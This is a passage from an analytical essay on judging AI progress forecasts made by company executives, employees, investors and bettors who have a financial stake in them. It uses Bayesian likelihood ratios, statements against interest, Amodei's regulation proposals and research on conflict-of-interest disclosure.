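The first figure comes from the prospectus and the second from Anthropic's essay, which also reported the employees' estimates. The four figures are compatible because engineers can produce a lot of extra code that adds little. Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code. A company can therefore sound faster or slower by choosing a different measure, without saying anything false.

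### What a track record can't reveal

Each explanation for the analyst who stays at 80% after a failed trial could also explain Amodei's response in October 2025. Greenblatt points to a strategic reason, since Amodei had an incentive to suggest that AI was advancing quickly and that his forecast had come true. Amodei would have said the same thing if his belief were motivated, because someone who hopes to be right may remember the teams that had reached 90% and forget the rest. Greenblatt thinks Amodei's similar remark in September came from a vague sense of the numbers, which is closer to an honest error. Amodei also had access to internal figures that Greenblatt lacked, and some of them might have supported a broader definition of code.

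More forecasts from the heads of AI companies wouldn't show whether money shapes their views, because they have both the largest stake in rapid progress and the best access to unreleased models. If they keep forecasting faster progress than professors do, either their shares or their information could explain it. They may also have joined or founded these companies because they already expected rapid progress. Checking whether their forecasts come true won't settle the question either, because an executive who believes in fast progress only because of her shares will still look well informed if progress is fast. The same problem applies to a sceptic who ignores good evidence and turns out to be right.

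The public also hears about an unrepresentative set of forecasts. Journalists quote famous forecasters who made specific predictions that proved wrong, or who have recently expressed regret about their forecasts. Executives who never give a date that could prove wrong get no such coverage, and neither do researchers who quietly move a forecast from 2035 to 2030. Greenblatt worried that criticising Amodei would discourage company leaders from making checkable forecasts at all, and therefore praised Amodei for having made one.

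A comparison of forecasters by employer would be more informative if it followed the same people over time. Suppose a researcher moves from a university to an AI company, receives shares, and shortens her AI timeline by three years. The shares may have influenced her, or she may have learned something from her new colleagues. If she later leaves, sells the shares and keeps the shorter timeline, it becomes more likely that she learned something, though people can also keep a belief after the motive for it has gone. The Forecasting Research Institute has announced a panel that will repeatedly collect experts' predictions about AI. It could allow this comparison if it also recorded each expert's employer and shareholdings.

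## How much weight to give an AI forecast from an interested party

Bayes' rule can help a listener decide how far to believe a forecast without knowing whether the executive's shares have shaped it. The forecast is evidence, and the listener can estimate how much more likely the executive would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. The listener doesn't need to know whether she is lying, deceiving herself or just optimistic.

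### What a predictable forecast is worth

Suppose a listener gives some AI milestone a 30% chance of arriving by 2029, which is odds of 3 to 7. The founder of an AI company would have a 90% chance of predicting the milestone if it will arrive by then and an 80% chance if it won't, since he needs investors either way. A disinterested expert would have a 60% chance of predicting it if it will arrive by then and a 20% chance if it won't.

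| What the listener hears | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Founder predicts the milestone | 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 | 32.5% |
| Founder denies it | 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 | 18% |
| Expert predicts it | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 | 56% |
| Expert denies it | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | 18% |

The founder's prediction is very weak evidence because he would probably have made it anyway. Ten such founders, each with independent information, would move the listener only as far as one expert does. Real founders hear the same rumours and court the same investors, so ten of them would count for less than one expert. But a denial from the founder halves the listener's odds, exactly as a denial from the expert does.

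People sometimes become more sceptical after hearing a self-serving prediction. That would make sense only if the founder were more likely to predict the milestone when it won't be reached than when it will. If he is equally likely to predict it either way, the likelihood ratio is one and the listener should stay at 30%.

Most arguments about such forecasts are about the 0.8. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University has suggested that people who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to join the companies using them (reported in Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). If so, many insiders would sincerely predict the milestone even if it weren't coming and their shares had no effect on them, so their sincerity wouldn't make the prediction stronger evidence.

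### A stake does not refute an argument

The calculation covers only the founder's word. He may also offer an argument, for example that test scores have risen steadily with computing power and that companies have already ordered the chips for several more years of growth. A listener can check those figures, and whether the conclusion follows from them, without trusting him. Rejecting the argument because he owns shares is a fallacy called the circumstantial *ad hominem*.

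Having a stake in what people believe doesn't make a forecaster wrong. A founder may gain if people expect a milestone by 2029, while a professional sceptic gains if they don't. If having a stake made people wrong, both forecasts would be wrong, which is impossible because the milestone will either arrive by then or not.

The founder's stake does matter when a premise depends on his word, as with an internal result that nobody else has seen. It is also a reason to ask what he left out. If a company runs ten tests and publishes only the three that went well, those results may be accurate but still be poor evidence. The listener should look for the other seven, or ask a critic about them, rather than dismiss the three.

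### When an insider is worth hearing

Inside knowledge can outweigh a stake. Take an executive who has seen unreleased results that point to the right answer 90% of the time. Sometimes she honestly reports what they show. Otherwise she predicts the milestone regardless. A listener who starts at 30% should respond as follows:

| How often she is honest | Estimate after she predicts the milestone | Estimate after she denies it |
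|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34% | 5% |
| 50% | 43% | 5% |
| 80% | 58% | 5% |
| 100% | 79% | 5% |

If the forecaster is honest more than about 77% of the time, the listener should give her prediction more weight than the disinterested expert's, even though she owns shares. The listener should give no weight to a prediction from an outsider who has no stake and no information.

Her denial is equally strong evidence in every row, because she denies the milestone only when she is being honest. This holds even if she is honest only one time in five. A *statement against interest*, one that harms the person who makes it, can therefore be convincing from someone whose other statements are not. American courts admit some second-hand testimony on similar grounds.

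The same is true of the founder in the earlier example, but his information is worse. His results are right only two thirds of the time and he is honest 30% of the time, so his denial lowers the estimate to 18% rather than 5%. A statement against interest is good evidence of what a person believes, but it can't be more reliable than the information behind the belief.

The forecast also has to go against all of the forecaster's interests. An executive who wants to calm a regulator, or to buy out an early investor cheaply, might gain by announcing that the milestone is far away.

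### Amodei's proposals

Requests for regulation are hard to classify for this reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. He rejected a general pause. He had acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that such advocacy gets Anthropic accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

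On the day the November essay appeared, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, alleged regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that the rules would impose fixed costs that large companies can absorb and start-ups can't. An audit costing $20 million a year would be a minor expense for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but it would ruin one with revenue of $30 million. Sacks also objected that a threshold based on computing power would catch developers of much less capable systems, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

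Warnings can also work as advertising. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield in 2025 that companies in effect tell the public "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it", which leaves the public dependent on them.

Some details of the plan are hard to explain as regulatory capture. A company seeking protection would normally want a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits if it complies. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei opposes both. Amodei writes that states should mostly be free to go further, and that a company that obeys the law should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A cynic could reply that he risks nothing by proposing generous terms in a bill that Congress may never pass.

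Anthropic has also accepted some delays on its own. It postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). But Amodei recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A company might ask for a long wait by law and adopt a short one alone because it sincerely feared falling behind its rivals, or because it wanted credit for caution while giving up little, so the 14-day wait is weak evidence for either motive.

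Critics disagree about what better evidence would be. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the danger calls for stopping and finds 14 days absurdly inadequate. Sacks told CBS News in September that fear of AI was becoming "a panic". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he has also said the companies are free to slow down without asking for anything in return. A long slowdown by one company would be a more convincing statement against interest. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but he is testifying in his own favour. Mowshowitz finds that the company sometimes makes a short-term sacrifice to do the right thing and at other times doesn't.

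Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early on the day the essay came out. Investors who expected the rules to hold back competitors would have bought, but the rise is poor evidence of that motive because the shares had been volatile since their debut earlier in the month and had fallen below the offer price the week before. Even if the rules would make Anthropic money, the proposal could still be sincere.

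Suppose the listener thinks there is a 30% chance that AI poses serious danger, and that Amodei would issue these warnings with probability 0.9 if the danger is serious and 0.6 if it isn't. The warnings should raise her estimate to 39%. If Sacks is completely right about the motive, and Amodei would issue the warnings regardless, she should stay at 30%, because proof of that motive would cancel the warnings as evidence for the danger but wouldn't be evidence against it. The leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar appeals on the same day, but large companies all benefit from rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow, so their agreement adds little.

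Sacks also has interests of his own, since he spent much of his career investing in start-ups, but they don't weaken his argument about fixed costs. Legislators could address it by exempting small developers, without settling what Amodei's motives are.

### Staff who walk away from money

Employees who criticise their own company seem more credible than its chief executive. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer think it is safe to release their companies' most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. These employees have seen the models, and those who own shares could lose money if their employers agreed with them.

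A less favourable reading of alarm among Anthropic employees is that they were worried before they joined. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. Someone who joined because AI frightened her might be alarmed by whatever she found there. Her alarm is most informative if it has grown since she joined, or if colleagues who joined for other reasons share it.

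When Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He believed refusing would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth, though OpenAI later said it would not take back former staff's shares. His refusal is excellent evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that his forecasts are right, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. He has since built a reputation on those forecasts, which gives him a stake in their conclusions that he didn't have when he resigned.

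The number of resignations also has to be compared with the number that would happen anyway. If one employee in a thousand would resign in alarm each year whatever the models were like, a company with 5,000 staff should expect five such resignations a year, so only a number well above five, such as thirty, would be evidence of danger. Newspapers report the resignations but rarely report how many people saw the same models and stayed. Those who stayed aren't neutral either, since the company still pays them.

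### Investors who buy what they predict

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays in June 2024 arguing that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He was already launching an investment firm focused on AGI, so he had a financial interest in the forecast. But he may well have started the firm because he believed the forecast, and investing on the basis of a forecast shows more commitment than only publishing it.

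On the other hand, an investor who has already bought can profit from persuading others, just as a founder with shares to sell can. Fund managers also earn fees on other people's money, so they may lose much less than their clients if the forecast is wrong. The investments could also pay off without AGI if demand for chips and electricity is strong. A listener would learn more from the investor's later trades. If he sells while still predicting rapid progress, his trades are a better guide to his beliefs than his predictions, unless he is selling only because prices have already risen to match the forecast.

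### Bets on AI

A bet is supposed to make forecasters lose money if a convenient forecast turns out to be wrong. But people who have bet on AI have also had to agree on a test, a judge and the odds, and each of these has limited what onlookers could learn from the bet.

Bryan Caplan's experience is the most encouraging. In January 2023, ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm, and he bet Matthew Barnett, who studies AI progress, that no AI would get A's on five of six of his exams by January 2029. About two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm. Caplan marked the paper himself and gave the A against his own interest, since a low grade would have helped protect his money and his unbeaten record. He also changed his mind in public, writing that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades and that this was the wolf. Without the bet he might have paid less attention to the result,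 though anyone would have found an A on their own exam hard to explain away.

A vaguer test is easier to dispute. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader that image generators would manage to draw a set of awkward scenes by mid-2025. He declared victory after three months, withdrew the claim when readers disputed the pictures, and declared victory again in 2025 based on a newer model's pictures.

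Even an undisputed result can do little to settle the main disagreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who expected more gradual progress, recorded their odds that an AI would reach gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16% and Christiano 8%. AI reached that level in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's forecast by about 2 to 1. A failure would have favoured Christiano's by only 92 to 84. Neither result would have been much evidence about whether AI will be fatal.

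Lopsided odds can hide what a bettor thinks. At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would manage eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would give $2,000 to charity if it did, and Brundage would give $20,000 if it didn't. At those odds, the bet made financial sense for Marcus if he put AI's chances anywhere below 91%, so he could have taken it even if he thought AI would probably succeed.

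### How disclosure can make advice worse

Knowing what a forecaster owns may not be enough to judge the forecast. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) observes that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest include disclosure, but *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can backfire. In the experiment, advisers gave other participants an estimate of the value of a jar of coins, and those participants earned more the closer their own guess was to the true value. Some advisers had a financial reason to mislead them. Disclosing this conflict led advisers to exaggerate more, and participants who knew about it still discounted the advice too little.

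Some invented figures show how the two effects combine. Say the jar holds $15. An adviser with a secret conflict says $19, and the participant takes off $1 out of general caution and guesses $18. When the participant knows about the conflict, the adviser says $23, and the participant takes off $3 and guesses $20. Although the participant is more suspicious, her error grows from $3 to $5.

Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerate partly to offset the discount they expect listeners to apply, and partly because they feel exaggeration is acceptable once the listener has been warned, an effect called moral licensing. They examined both explanations in follow-up studies, published as *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

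Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Disclosure is less likely to help readers judge a forecast from an AI founder, who may sincerely believe it. Deck and Tracy add in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Competition offers less reassurance about a forecast for 2029, because clients will have to choose between forecasters long before they learn who was right.

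The field evidence comes mostly from medicine and is mixed. According to studies reviewed in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, both branded and generic. A federal law that made drug companies' payments to doctors public had little effect on the average payment, but the companies paid larger sums to fewer doctors.

Listeners already know that the founder of an AI company owns part of it, so a general disclosure would add almost nothing. It would be more useful to disclose how many shares he has, when he can sell them and whether he has been selling. Even with those details, a listener might not discount his forecast enough. If she thinks he would predict a milestone 50% of the time when it isn't coming, but the true figure is 80%, his prediction will raise her estimate of the milestone's probability from 30% to 44%,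 when it should raise it only to 32.5%.

### Naming the evidence in advance

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. The company has also said it will extend its training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Both are commitments to respond to evidence, but outsiders can't check whether Anthropic is keeping them without knowing what evidence would count.

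A founder could be more specific. He might state that if the milestone is coming by 2029, AI has an 80% chance of passing some intermediate test by the end of 2027, and that otherwise the chance is 30%. If he now gives the milestone 90% and AI doesn't pass, he should drop to 72% by his own figures. He could still refuse, as many of Lilley and Wheaton's participants did when they learned an unwelcome fact, but everyone could see how far his revision fell short. A listener could also use the same two probabilities to revise her own estimate, whether or not he revises his.

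A suitable test is hard to find. In the eight-week exchange between people worried about AI and sceptics, one of the best tests anyone found would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap between the two groups. A founder also has reason to choose a test he expects AI to pass, so someone who disagrees with him should help choose it.

### Scoring by somebody else

An independent scorer can stop forecasters from choosing their own questions, redefining their terms and forgetting their misses. But it takes many forecasts to detect even a large exaggeration. Suppose a chief executive gives 80% to events that happen 60% of the time. Under the quadratic rule, her average penalty is 0.04 per question higher than that of a forecaster who says 60%. Because of luck, the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.196. To detect the exaggeration at the usual threshold of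 two standard errors, the scorer needs (2 × 0.196 / 0.04)² ≈ 96 questions.

That would take her 32 years at three dated forecasts a year, and longer if the questions were related, as most questions about AI are. A scorer could get enough answers much sooner by asking several hundred employees and outsiders the same short-range questions, keeping their names private and recording who holds shares. That would show whether shareholders as a group exaggerate, but not whether any one of them does.
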